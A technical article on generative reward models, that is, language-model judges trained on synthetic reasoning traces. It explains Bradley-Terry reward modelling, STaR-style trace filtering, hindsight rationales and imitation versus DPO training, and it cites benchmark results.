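# Synthetic reasoning traces as training data for generative reward models

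## Reward models and judges that write out their reasoning

A generative reward model is a language model that compares or scores answers by writing text, often a passage of reasoning (the reasoning trace) followed by a verdict on which answer is better. Developers use these verdicts to rank answers and to train other language models. Hardly anyone has written reasoning traces by hand in large numbers, so nearly all the traces used as training data are synthetic, meaning that language models wrote them and developers filtered them. Several research groups proposed training judges this way in 2024, as an alternative to the standard reward model, which gives each answer a single number and no explanation.

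### Why developers train on preferences

A newly pretrained language model continues whatever text it is given. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies the name, then continues with unrelated calendar entries and scraps of web pages. Training on sample questions and answers turns such a model into a usable assistant. But this training teaches the model to reproduce particular answers, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and many requests have no single right answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) mentions the request for an engaging story, which depends on creativity, pace and plot, none of which a program can easily check. A person can still read two stories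 and pick the better one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such comparisons into a training signal. In Lambert's outline, developers start from a model that follows instructions, collect human comparisons of answers, and fit a reward model to those comparisons. The model being trained, called the policy, then writes answers to many prompts. The reward model scores these answers, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last stage produces far more answers than people could read, so a model has to score them instead.

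The scores are only a proxy for what people want, and optimizing too hard against a proxy produces answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, write the goal of the policy $\pi_\theta$ as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

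Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $r$ the reward model's score. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

### The scalar reward model

In the standard design, developers take a language model and add a small linear layer that converts its internal state at the last token of an answer into one number. The result is a scalar reward model. The training data contain no numbers of that kind, only comparisons, so the developers need a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each item a strength $p>0$ and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. With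 strengths of the form $p=e^{r}$, the score $r$ can be any number, positive or negative, and the formula becomes

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the first answer about 69% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would yield the same prediction because, as Lambert stresses, only the difference between scores matters.

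Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

In the example, the loss is about 0.37 if the rater chose the answer that scored 1.2, and about 1.17 if the rater chose the other. Widening a correct gap from 0.8 to 2 would raise the predicted probability to 0.88 and cut the loss to 0.13. Over many thousands of pairs, the optimizer widens score gaps that agree with the raters' choices and narrows those that don't.

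In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) object that a single number does not explain why the model gave that score, and that this design makes no use of the model's ability to write. They also argue that the new output layer gives the model a different task from the one it was pretrained for, which can distort what it has learned and make it perform worse on data that differ in kind from the training set (out-of-distribution data).

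### From prompted judge to generative reward model

The other precursor of the generative reward model involves no training. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted a cheaper substitute for human raters in evaluating chatbots, so they prompted a strong language model to do the rating. They gave it a question and two answers, and instructed it to compare the answers impartially on points such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, explain its comparison briefly, and then give a verdict in a fixed format (A, B or a tie). They also told it not to favour an answer for its position, its length or the name of the assistant.

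Zheng and colleagues describe two variants. In the first, the judge grades a single answer on a scale. This avoids comparing every pair of models, the number of which grows quadratically, but absolute grades may shift if the judge model changes. In the second, the prompt includes a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. For pairwise comparisons, they recommend reducing sensitivity to order by running the judge once in each order and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times.

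A prompted judge applies the standard of quality it learned in its own training, which may differ from the preferences a developer wants to capture. Mahan and colleagues cite this possible mismatch as their reason for training a prompted judge on a preference dataset until its verdicts fit the recorded choices. Lambert puts prompted and trained judges under one heading, and their prompts can be almost identical, but only a trained judge has had its weights updated for judging.

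### Three ways to obtain a preference

A scalar reward model reads each answer separately. The preference is the difference between two scores, passed through $\sigma$.

An answer-only judge reads the prompt and both answers together, then immediately outputs its verdict as a single token, such as "A" or "B". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of "A" can serve as the probability that the first answer is better. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) score one answer at a time in the same way. Their prompt ends with the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability of "Yes". The judge remains an ordinary language model, with no extra output layer.

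A reasoning judge writes a trace first. If $z$ is the trace and $v$ the verdict, the probability of the whole output splits into two factors:

$$P(z,v\mid x,y_1,y_2)=P(z\mid x,y_1,y_2)\;P(v\mid x,y_1,y_2,z)$$

The verdict thus depends on a randomly sampled trace, and a second sample may lead to a different verdict. Mahan and colleagues give an example in which the user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark", and answer B is a sentence listing sharks, whales and dolphins. A scalar reward model would return a number for each answer. The trace starts with B's advantage in detail, then turns to the fact that B names three species when the user asked for two, and ends with a verdict for A.

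Pan and colleagues divide the field slightly differently. They call scalar models "discriminative" and split generative models into "probability-based" judges, whose score is a token probability, and "critique-based" judges, whose output is textual feedback. A judge that writes a trace and then yields a token probability can be probability-based in their scheme, but here it counts as a reasoning judge.

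Judges that read both answers together are also less constrained than scalar models. A scalar model gives each answer a single score, so if it scores A above B and B above C, it must score A above C. A pairwise judge can prefer A to B and B to C but still prefer C to A. Mahan and colleagues consider this an advantage because the judge can represent preferences that no single score could, but it also allows judgments that are simply inconsistent.

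Some training algorithms for policies need a number and not a verdict. Inverting the Bradley-Terry formula supplies one, as Mahan and colleagues point out. If $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers an answer to some fixed reference answer, then

$$r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and a $p$ of 0.69 gives back the difference of 0.8 from the earlier example.

The practical drawback of traces is the compute they require. A scalar reward model uses about as much compute to score a response as a language model uses to generate one token, whereas a reasoning judge may write hundreds of tokens for each verdict. Wang and colleagues put the difference at more than a hundredfold and consider it a serious obstacle to using such judges in RLHF, which needs scores throughout training.

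### Why the traces are synthetic

Training a judge on examples of reasoning requires comparisons that include the reasoning, which preference datasets seldom do. The usual record consists of a prompt, two answers and a binary label showing which answer was preferred. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes this kind of comparison as one of the simplest and most common forms of human feedback.

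*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the open datasets then available. All five human preference datasets in the survey contained scores or rankings but no written criticism, and the largest, from Anthropic, had 118,263 comparisons. The only collection of critiques written by people had 1,317. HelpSteer3 (Wang and colleagues) is unusual because it later asked annotators to justify each choice, but the justifications were one or two sentences, between 10 and 50 words. A note of that length can name the deciding point but can't work through both answers the way a trace does, and collecting these notes took more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions.

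Zhang and colleagues add that human-written rationales become more expensive and harder to obtain as models become better than people at the reasoning involved. So developers have a model write the traces, and typically keep those whose verdict matches the known label. The method works at scale because it requires only correct verdicts, which the datasets already contain. But since the reasoning itself isn't checked, a bad argument that reaches the right verdict can be kept. The practice has continued since the early papers. In *Judging the Justification* (2026), the pool for each training example consists of three judgments from OpenAI's GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

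### Training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example texts by raising the probability it assigns to each next token in them.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model, and needs no separate reward model. The texts can be answers to a user or traces from a judge. *Judging the Justification* uses SFT, then DPO on pairs of judge traces.

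Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, each output receives a reward, and the optimizer makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The reward for a judge can be very simple. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a judge of short stories with a binary reward based on whether the verdict matches the known preference.

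### Datasets and benchmarks

A few datasets and tests recur throughout this research. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), for instance, still uses UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 for training and RewardBench and RM-Bench for testing. The datasets' labels come from different sources. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 score every answer in UltraFeedback on four aspects, with a written rationale for each score, so a judge that agrees with those labels is mainly agreeing with GPT-4. For UltraInteract, introduced in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) chose problems with known solutions and paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one instead of collecting ordinary preference labels.

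| Name | Contents | Who or what supplied the labels | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Training data: about 64,000 general instructions, four answers to each | GPT-4 | Cui and colleagues |
| UltraInteract | Training data: about 220,000 pairs in mathematics, coding and logic | Comparison with known solutions | Yuan and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 (preference version) | Training data: 9,125 general comparisons | Human annotators, three to five per comparison | Wang and colleagues |
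| HelpSteer3 (preference version) | Training data: 40,476 comparisons, including science, code and 13 languages besides English | Human annotators, with specialists for science, code and languages | Wang and colleagues |
| RewardBench | Test for reward models: chat, hard chat, reasoning, safety | Mixed; known answers for some tasks, GPT-4 for some hard chat pairs | Wang and colleagues |
| RM-Bench | Test for reward models: chat, mathematics, code, safety, with length and formatting varied on purpose | Correctness; for chat, sound GPT-4o answers against versions with planted errors, checked by people | Wang and colleagues |
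| JudgeBench | Test for judges: knowledge, logical reasoning, mathematics, coding | Correctness of the answers | Wang and colleagues |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions in eight categories | Human experts, about 3,000 votes | Zheng and colleagues |

Researchers can test judges against the expert votes in MT-Bench. Developers also give its questions to a trained policy and have a GPT-4 model grade the replies, so that score uses no human labels.

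Wang and colleagues found that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct answers put the result in a box while the incorrect ones put it after a heading, so a reward model could do well there by recognizing the layout. They also suspect that the pairs labelled by GPT-4 favour reward models trained on data from GPT-4, such as UltraFeedback.

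## How reasoning traces are generated and filtered

The reasoning missing from preference datasets can come from the judge itself, a judge that is shown the correct verdict in advance, a stronger model, or a separate model that only writes justifications.

### Sampling from the judge itself

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the Self-Taught Reasoner, the method behind several later pipelines for judges. They started with GPT-J (6 billion parameters), a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples of reasoning. The model wrote a rationale and an answer for every question. They kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer and, to limit overfitting, fine-tuned the original model on them rather than the previous round's model. The fine-tuned model then wrote the next round of rationales and answers, and they repeated the process until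 accuracy stopped rising.

Fine-tuning GPT-J on the answers alone gave 60.0% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. The loop gave 68.8%, although it trained on only about 70% of the questions.

To apply the loop to judges, Mahan and colleagues treat the prompt and its two answers as the question and the label as the solution. The check on the final answer then becomes a verdict filter: a trace enters the training set only if its verdict $v$ matches the known label $v^*$. Zelikman and colleagues point out that such a filter approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the notation for judges, the training signal is

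$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(v=v^*)\,\nabla\log P(z,v\mid x,y_1,y_2)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}(v=v^*)$ equals 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. A trace with a wrong verdict contributes nothing. A trace with a right verdict becomes more likely as a whole, including any sentences that are false or had no bearing on the verdict.

### Hindsight rationales

The loop produces no training examples from questions that the model never answers correctly, so progress eventually stalls. Zelikman and colleagues therefore add the right answer to the prompt as a hint and ask the model for a rationale that leads to it. They then remove the hint from the training example, so the model trains on the rationale as if no hint had been given. On CommonsenseQA, these rationales raised the share of questions usable for training from 70% to 87% and accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On grade-school mathematics,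 they raised accuracy only slightly, from 10.1% to 10.7%.

Developers of judges also adopted the use of hints. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, sample eight judgments for each pair of answers. If all eight favour the same answer, they prompt the model twice more, once with a correct hint and once with a false one, because their training method needs a right and a wrong judgment of the same pair. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, add hints because their model rarely judged some comparisons correctly in the limited number of samples they drew.

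A model given the correct verdict as a hint can reach it without any evidence. Liu and colleagues noticed that hinted traces sometimes cut the critique short, especially on reasoning tasks. *STaR* gives an example from a model that was also trained with hints. Asked where Billy might have been while waiting for his wife to arrive from France, the model wrote that people wait for flights at airports, then concluded that the answer was the train station, which was the option marked as correct.

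Mahan and colleagues trained a judge entirely on hindsight rationales. It matched their best reasoning judge on held-out data from UltraFeedback and UltraInteract, the sets it had trained on, but did worse on RewardBench than the model they had started from. They suspect the cause is a mismatch between the training traces and the text the judge would generate by itself. Hindsight rationales are off-policy, meaning they are not sampled from the model in training, and on unfamiliar tasks the judge may revert to reasoning unlike the traces it was trained on. The shortcuts that Liu and colleagues saw could also explain the result.

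### Traces from a stronger model

A stronger model can write the traces instead. For *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled pairs of answers and asked for a structured argument for the preferred answer in each. They appended the label to each argument and trained smaller judges on 8,700 such examples. These traces are hindsight rationales too, because the stronger model was given the label. Filtering by verdict would remove none of them, so their quality depends on the stronger model.

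Mahan and colleagues varied the model that generated the first round of traces, listed in the left column, but always trained the same judge, Llama 3.1 8B, by imitation. In later rounds, the judge generated its own traces.

| Writer of the first traces | Accuracy on UltraFeedback, rounds 1 to 3 (%) | Accuracy on RewardBench, rounds 1 to 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the judge itself | 68.6, 67.7, 67.4 | 77.3, 77.6, 77.1 |
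| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.5, 70.1, 69.6 | 77.1, 68.8, 63.4 |
| GPT-4 | 62.9, 68.6, 71.7 | 69.6, 75.6, 78.3 |

GPT-4 was by far the most capable model used to write traces, but the judge trained on its traces was the worst after one round. Two rounds of training on its own (on-policy) traces then made that judge the best in the table, while a judge trained only on GPT-4's reasoning stayed at 62.6% and 70.5%. Mahan and colleagues conclude that on-policy training matters. The judge in the middle row fits this conclusion less well, because its RewardBench accuracy fell by nearly 14 points after it also switched to training on its own traces.

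### Rationales for data that has none

In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) divide the work between two models. The first, which they call a preference-proving model, receives a prompt, two answers and a label, and writes a justification of the label. They trained it on HelpSteer3, using the annotators' written feedback as the rationales. They use a specialized model because, they argue, explaining a given preference takes much less annotated data than learning the preferences.

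The specialist then wrote rationales for a million labelled comparisons from open datasets, and the second model, the judge, trained on them. Three batches of half a million unlabelled comparisons each followed, with material from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. For each batch, the judge predicted the labels, the specialist wrote rationales for them, and the judge trained again on all the data so far. The resulting judge beat judges trained on the same labels without rationales.

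In the unlabelled stage, the specialist judge can justify a wrong label as readily as a right one. The developers therefore take a majority vote over several predictions, discard labels below a confidence threshold, and use simple rules to remove rationales that are malformed, far too long or do not state the predicted preference. These checks do not catch errors that the judge makes confidently and consistently.

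### A pipeline without human preference labels

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, use no human preferences at all. They construct pairs in which one answer should be worse, so the label comes from the construction. The pipeline has five steps:

1. Mixtral, an open model, sorts user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, into categories. The developers keep 20,582 prompts from the reasoning category, expecting these to be challenging.
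2. Mixtral answers each prompt normally. It then writes an altered prompt, closely related but different in meaning, and answers that one as well as it can. The second answer becomes the worse answer to the original prompt.
3. The developers shuffle the order of the two answers and sample 15 judgments of each pair. They keep one judgment at random from those with the right verdict, and drop the pair if there are none.
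4. They balance the set so that "A is better" and "B is better" occur equally often.
5. They fine-tune Llama 3 70B on the result. The new judge writes the next round's judgments, but training always restarts from the original Llama model (the seed model).

The judge's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3% over five rounds. Training with the altered prompts from the second step brought the judge to 83.8%, compared with 80.7% when the developers instead asked for a bad answer to the original prompt.

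Using Mixtral instead of Llama for the first round of judgments also helped. With the same Mixtral answers, training on Mixtral's judgments produced a judge with 83.9% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for Llama's own judgments. Most of the difference was in the safety category. On-policy traces therefore did worse here, unlike in Mahan and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4. Whether a judge should learn from its own reasoning or another model's seems to depend on the pair of models.

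Wang and colleagues also compared pairs from four sources, using each for one round of training. The figures are percentages correct on RewardBench overall and in each of its four categories.

| Source of the pairs | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed model) | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Safety | 79.6 | 97.2 | 55.4 | 87.0 | 78.8 |
| Math | 79.3 | 96.1 | 58.8 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
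| Coding | 79.4 | 96.6 | 55.9 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
| Reasoning | 83.5 | 97.5 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |

Safety data raised the safety score most, and math data raised the reasoning score most. But coding data also raised the safety score by 16 points, so part of the benefit probably comes from general practice at judging. Only the reasoning prompts improved the hard chat score. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subject matter, because the pairs were also built differently. The safety pairs used human preferences from an Anthropic dataset, while the math pairs matched correct solutions with incorrect ones.

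### What the verdict filter lets through

One training example printed in *Self-Taught Evaluators* concerns the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers give 35%, with the same formula and nearly the same wording. The judge model rates them on five criteria, scores them equally on four, and picks A because it uses the phrase "percentage difference" where B has "percentage calculation". The verdict matched the constructed label, although the answers gave almost no basis for preferring one over the other.

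Such traces could be common. A judge that picks at random has a chance of $1-(1/2)^{15}$, or 99.997%, of being right at least once in 15 tries on a given pair. Out of 20,582 pairs, the filter would discard fewer than one pair on average.

Now suppose that a judge finds the real reason on a share $q$ of the pairs and guesses on the rest, with a chance $g$ of guessing right. If the developers draw one trace per pair, the share of lucky guesses among the traces they keep is

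$$\frac{(1-q)\,g}{q+(1-q)\,g}$$

With $q=0.4$ and $g=0.5$, 40% of the pairs yield a sound trace and 30% a lucky one, so lucky guesses make up 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, of the training set. If the developers draw 15 samples per pair and keep one correct trace, the lucky share rises to about 60%, because nearly every pair now yields a trace, including the 60% on which the judge only guesses. This increase assumes that the judge always finds the reason on some pairs and never on others. If each sample instead had an independent 40% chance of finding the reason, the lucky share would stay at 43% however many samples the developers drew. A real judge presumably falls between these two cases.

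The problem arises because there are only two possible verdicts. With five options, as in CommonsenseQA, $g$ is 0.2 and the lucky share in the one-sample case falls to 23%. In mathematics with open-ended answers, $g$ is close to zero. Zelikman and colleagues warned in 2022 that binary decisions would yield many poor rationales, and they left the filtering of bad reasoning as an open problem. They also tried replacing hints with more samples drawn at a higher temperature (a setting that makes outputs more varied). This led to more right answers with wrong reasoning and to worse models, and in arithmetic the written working became meaningless.

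The 40% in the calculation is an assumption, but measurements suggest that the problem is real. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found flawed critiques behind 26% of the correct verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter judge in the RM-R1 series.

### Finer filters

Since many traces for a pair may pass the verdict filter, developers can try to pick the best of them. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, use the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words. They first train a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, by reinforcement learning on verdicts alone. This model writes several traces per pair, and each trace with a correct verdict gets the score

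$$R^*=\bar p(\text{trace})\times\bar p(\text{verdict})$$

where $\bar p$ is the average probability of the tokens in that part of the text. A fluent trace with an average of 0.8 and a verdict at 0.99 scores 0.79. A hesitant one with 0.6 and 0.9 scores 0.54. The developers keep the highest-scoring trace for each pair, on the view that good reasoning is direct and free of speculative detours.

They tested the score by training three models on traces selected by $R^*$ and on correct traces picked at random.

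| Model | RewardBench, untrained (%) | Random correct traces (%) | Traces selected by $R^*$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3 | 81.9 | 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.8 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 82.3 | 88.8 | 89.6 |

Training on correct traces without further selection raised scores by 4 to 11 points. Selecting among them by $R^*$ added less than one point, though it helped all three models. The small effect is perhaps unsurprising, because $R^*$ measures how confidently the model wrote, and a lucky guess written in smooth stock phrases would score well.

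The selection rule in *GRAM-R²* targets stock phrases directly. For each candidate proof $\hat z$ of a label $l$, given the prompt and answers $s$, Wang and colleagues compute

$$\text{Score}=-\frac{\log P(\hat z\mid s,l)}{\log P(\hat z)}$$

and prefer scores close to zero. Say a specific proof has a log-probability of −50 in context and −200 on its own. Its score is −0.25. A generic proof with −40 in context and −50 on its own scores −0.8 and loses, even though the model found it more likely in context. $R^*$ would tend to favour the generic text. Neither score checks whether the reasons are true, and *GRAM-R²* gives no comparison with random selection that would show what its rule adds.

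Checking the reasons themselves is harder. In their study of flawed critiques, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand and tested automatic ways to identify the sound ones. When asked only whether a critique was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5 mini 49%. When the models instead compared the critique's core arguments with a human annotator's, accuracy rose to 92% and 86%. This is a large improvement, although the sample is tiny. They use the comparison as a reward during training, but it could also serve as a filter wherever human critiques exist.

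When even labels are missing, agreement between outputs can replace them. *ConsistRM* (2026) derives its training signal from the consistency of several outputs, which is similar to a suggestion in *STaR* to treat the majority answer as correct. Relying on agreement removes erratic judgments but keeps any mistake that most of the samples share.

Liu and colleagues discard traces with wrong verdicts, and also drop every comparison that the model judges correctly in all its samples, as too easy to teach anything. Under the simple assumptions of the lucky-guess calculation, this second filter would remove exactly the pairs whose reasons the judge reliably finds and keep those on which it guesses. Real pairs don't divide this cleanly, and Liu and colleagues use this stage mainly to teach the format before reinforcement learning. Their data also include comparisons of more than two answers, where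 a guess is less likely to be right.

### Answer order, easy pairs and lost examples

Position bias can get into the traces even when the answers are shuffled. Suppose a judge guesses, picking the second answer 70% of the time. With one sample per pair, it passes the filter on 70% of the pairs whose better answer comes second and on 30% of the others, so 70% of its surviving traces favour the second answer. The balancing step in *Self-Taught Evaluators* corrects these counts, but the judge from the fifth round still scored 91.1% on RewardBench when the better answer always came second and 85.5% when it always came first. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the average of the two.

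Constructed pairs can also be too easy. An answer to an altered prompt doesn't fully address the original one, so a judge may learn to spot that mismatch without learning to find flaws in an argument. The RewardBench results are consistent with this. Over five rounds, the judge gained 25 points on hard chat but only 2.5 on reasoning, although all its training prompts came from the reasoning category. One round of training on human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2, where both answers respond to the actual prompt, raised the reasoning score by 8 points.

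At the other extreme, no sample gets the pair right, and the filter drops it. If each sample has a 20% chance of the correct verdict, 15 samples all fail only 3.5% of the time. At a 5% chance they all fail 46% of the time, and at 1% they fail 86% of the time. The filter thus keeps nearly all the pairs on which the judge is uncertain but loses many of those on which it is almost always wrong, where correction would be most useful. Wang and colleagues expect the training set to grow as the judge improves and solves more pairs, which they describe as an automatic curriculum. That works only if training on the other pairs also reduces the judge's consistent errors. Hints can recover the lost pairs, but the model is then given the verdict before it writes the trace.

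## Training on traces by imitation and by contrast

A judge can learn by imitating the traces that a filter accepts, or by contrasting them with the traces that the filter rejects. Mahan and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2024 on the same small Llama model, and contrast did much better. Reinforcement learning has since become the common way to train reasoning judges, but these earlier training objectives are simpler and show what each kind of trace contributes.

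### Three objectives

Let $s$ stand for everything the judge reads, meaning the prompt and the two answers. $P_\theta$ is the probability that the judge, with weights $\theta$, assigns to a text, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training set. To train an answer-only judge, Mahan and colleagues raise the probability of the correct verdict $v^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(v^*\mid s)\big]$$

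If the judge gives the correct letter a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.36. This is ordinary classification, with the letters "A" and "B" as the two classes.

Training a reasoning judge by imitation adds a term for the trace $z$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(z\mid s)-\log P_\theta(v^*\mid s,z)\big]$$

The first term covers every token of the trace, often hundreds, while the second covers only the verdict. Mahan and colleagues apply this loss in two recipes. One, which they call STaR-SFT, uses the judge's own traces that passed the verdict filter, and the other uses hindsight rationales.

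Their third objective, STaR-DPO, needs two traces for the same comparison: a trace $z^+$ that led to the right verdict $v^+$, and a trace $z^-$ that led to the wrong verdict $v^-$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(u)\big],\qquad u=\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(z^+,v^+\mid s)}{P_{\text{ref}}(z^+,v^+\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(z^-,v^-\mid s)}{P_{\text{ref}}(z^-,v^-\mid s)}$$

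(The published formula lacks the minus sign.) $P_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the judge, so each logarithm measures how much more or less likely a trace has become since training began. This is the Bradley-Terry loss from reward modelling, except that it compares traces instead of answers.

At the start, the judge and its copy are identical, so $u=0$ and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the right trace by 1 and lowers that of the wrong one by 0.5. With $\beta=1$, the value Mahan and colleagues used, $u$ is 1.5 and the loss falls to 0.20. With $\beta=0.1$, the same change would lower the loss only to 0.62, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the judge move further from its starting point before the loss levels off. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. If the log-probability of the right trace fell by 2 and that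 of the wrong one by 5, the loss would still fall, to 0.05 with $\beta=1$.

### What a wrong trace adds

The earlier request for two ocean animals shows what imitation misses. The untrained judge considers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It repeatedly calls the longer answer more comprehensive and picks it, although that answer names three animals. The judge trained with STaR-DPO, whose trace was described earlier, also remarks on detail but bases its decision on the number of species.

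If one judge had written both traces during training, the verdict filter would discard the first and keep the second. Imitation would then make everything in the second trace more likely, including the remark about detail, which counted against the correct verdict. In a contrast between the two traces, that remark largely cancels out because it appears in both, while the sentence about the number of species appears in only one. The loss cannot isolate the sentence that mattered in any single pair, but over many pairs it makes the sentences that separate right verdicts from wrong ones more likely.

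A short calculation makes this more precise. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge gets a particular comparison right. The gradient $\nabla\log P_\theta(z,v\mid s)$ is the direction in which training has to move the weights to make a given output more likely. Averaged over everything the judge might write, this gradient is zero, because the probabilities always add up to one and cannot all rise. For right and wrong outputs separately, the averages are

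$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log P_\theta\mid\text{right}]=\frac{\nabla p}{p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\nabla\log P_\theta\mid\text{wrong}]=-\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}$$

So copying right traces pushes the judge towards a higher $p$, and so does making wrong ones less likely. With unlimited fresh samples, the filter would lose no information about which way to update the judge. But training sets contain one or a few traces per comparison, and most of any trace is wording that right and wrong traces share, such as restatements of the question. Imitation needs many samples to average out the effect of that wording, whereas contrast removes much of it within each pair.

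Contrast also gives more weight to rare mistakes. Subtracting the second average from the first gives $\nabla p/(p(1-p))$. If the judge is right 90% of the time, a right trace alone contributes $1.1\,\nabla p$ on average, and a pair contributes $11\,\nabla p$, times a constant that depends on $\beta$. A rare wrong trace is therefore very informative, but developers have to draw enough samples to find one.

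The judge learns little from the verdict term in the imitation loss, because after a trace has argued at length that A is better, the judge already gives the verdict "A" a probability close to 1. Anything the judge learns about preferences from imitation therefore has to come from the wording of the traces.

### The recipes compared

Mahan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on UltraFeedback and UltraInteract. They split each dataset into three equal parts and used one part per round. After each round, they generated the traces for the next part with the latest judge. The table shows accuracy after the first and third rounds, where each verdict is the majority vote of 32 samples. "Familiar" means held-out comparisons from the dataset used in training.

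| Recipe | UltraFeedback: familiar (%) | UltraFeedback: RewardBench (%) | UltraInteract: familiar (%) | UltraInteract: RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained reasoning judge | 67.8 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 77.8 |
| STaR-SFT | 68.6, then 67.4 | 77.3, then 77.1 | 75.0, then 80.1 | 74.2, then 72.0 |
| STaR-DPO | 71.3, then 73.6 | 81.3, then 82.6 | 86.5, then 90.2 | 78.0, then 79.2 |
| Hindsight rationales | 73.1, then 73.2 | 75.8, then 69.5 | 85.1, then 90.8 | 68.6, then 58.2 |

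On UltraFeedback, the judge trained to imitate filtered traces scored 67.4%, about the same as the untrained judge. STaR-DPO reached 73.9% in the paper's main comparison, slightly above the third-round figure in the table. On RewardBench, it was the most accurate of the three recipes and beat a scalar reward model trained on the same data.

Imitation did raise accuracy on UltraInteract by 11 points, though STaR-DPO gained nearly twice as much. The difference between the datasets may come from how often a right verdict depends on sound reasoning. In UltraInteract, one solution contains an error, and a judge that finds it writes a trace unlike its usual output. In UltraFeedback, both answers may be acceptable, and if the judge mostly guesses, the traces that pass the filter look much like those that fail, so copying them changes little.

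The recipes also learn from different comparisons. STaR-SFT never trains on a comparison that the judge got wrong. STaR-DPO needs at least one right and one wrong trace per comparison, so it drops those that the judge always gets right or always gets wrong. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled eight judgments for each of about 60,000 comparisons. Only 24,729 yielded a usable pair with Qwen3-4B, and 18,900 with the larger Gemma3-12B.

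Their results are also a more recent test of imitation and contrast, although they used human critiques for the imitation. The figures are averages over seven benchmarks for reward models.

| Judge | Untrained (%) | Imitation of human critiques (%) | DPO on the judge's own traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62.9 | 61.4 | 65.8 |
| Gemma3-12B | 63.1 | 65.2 | 66.9 |

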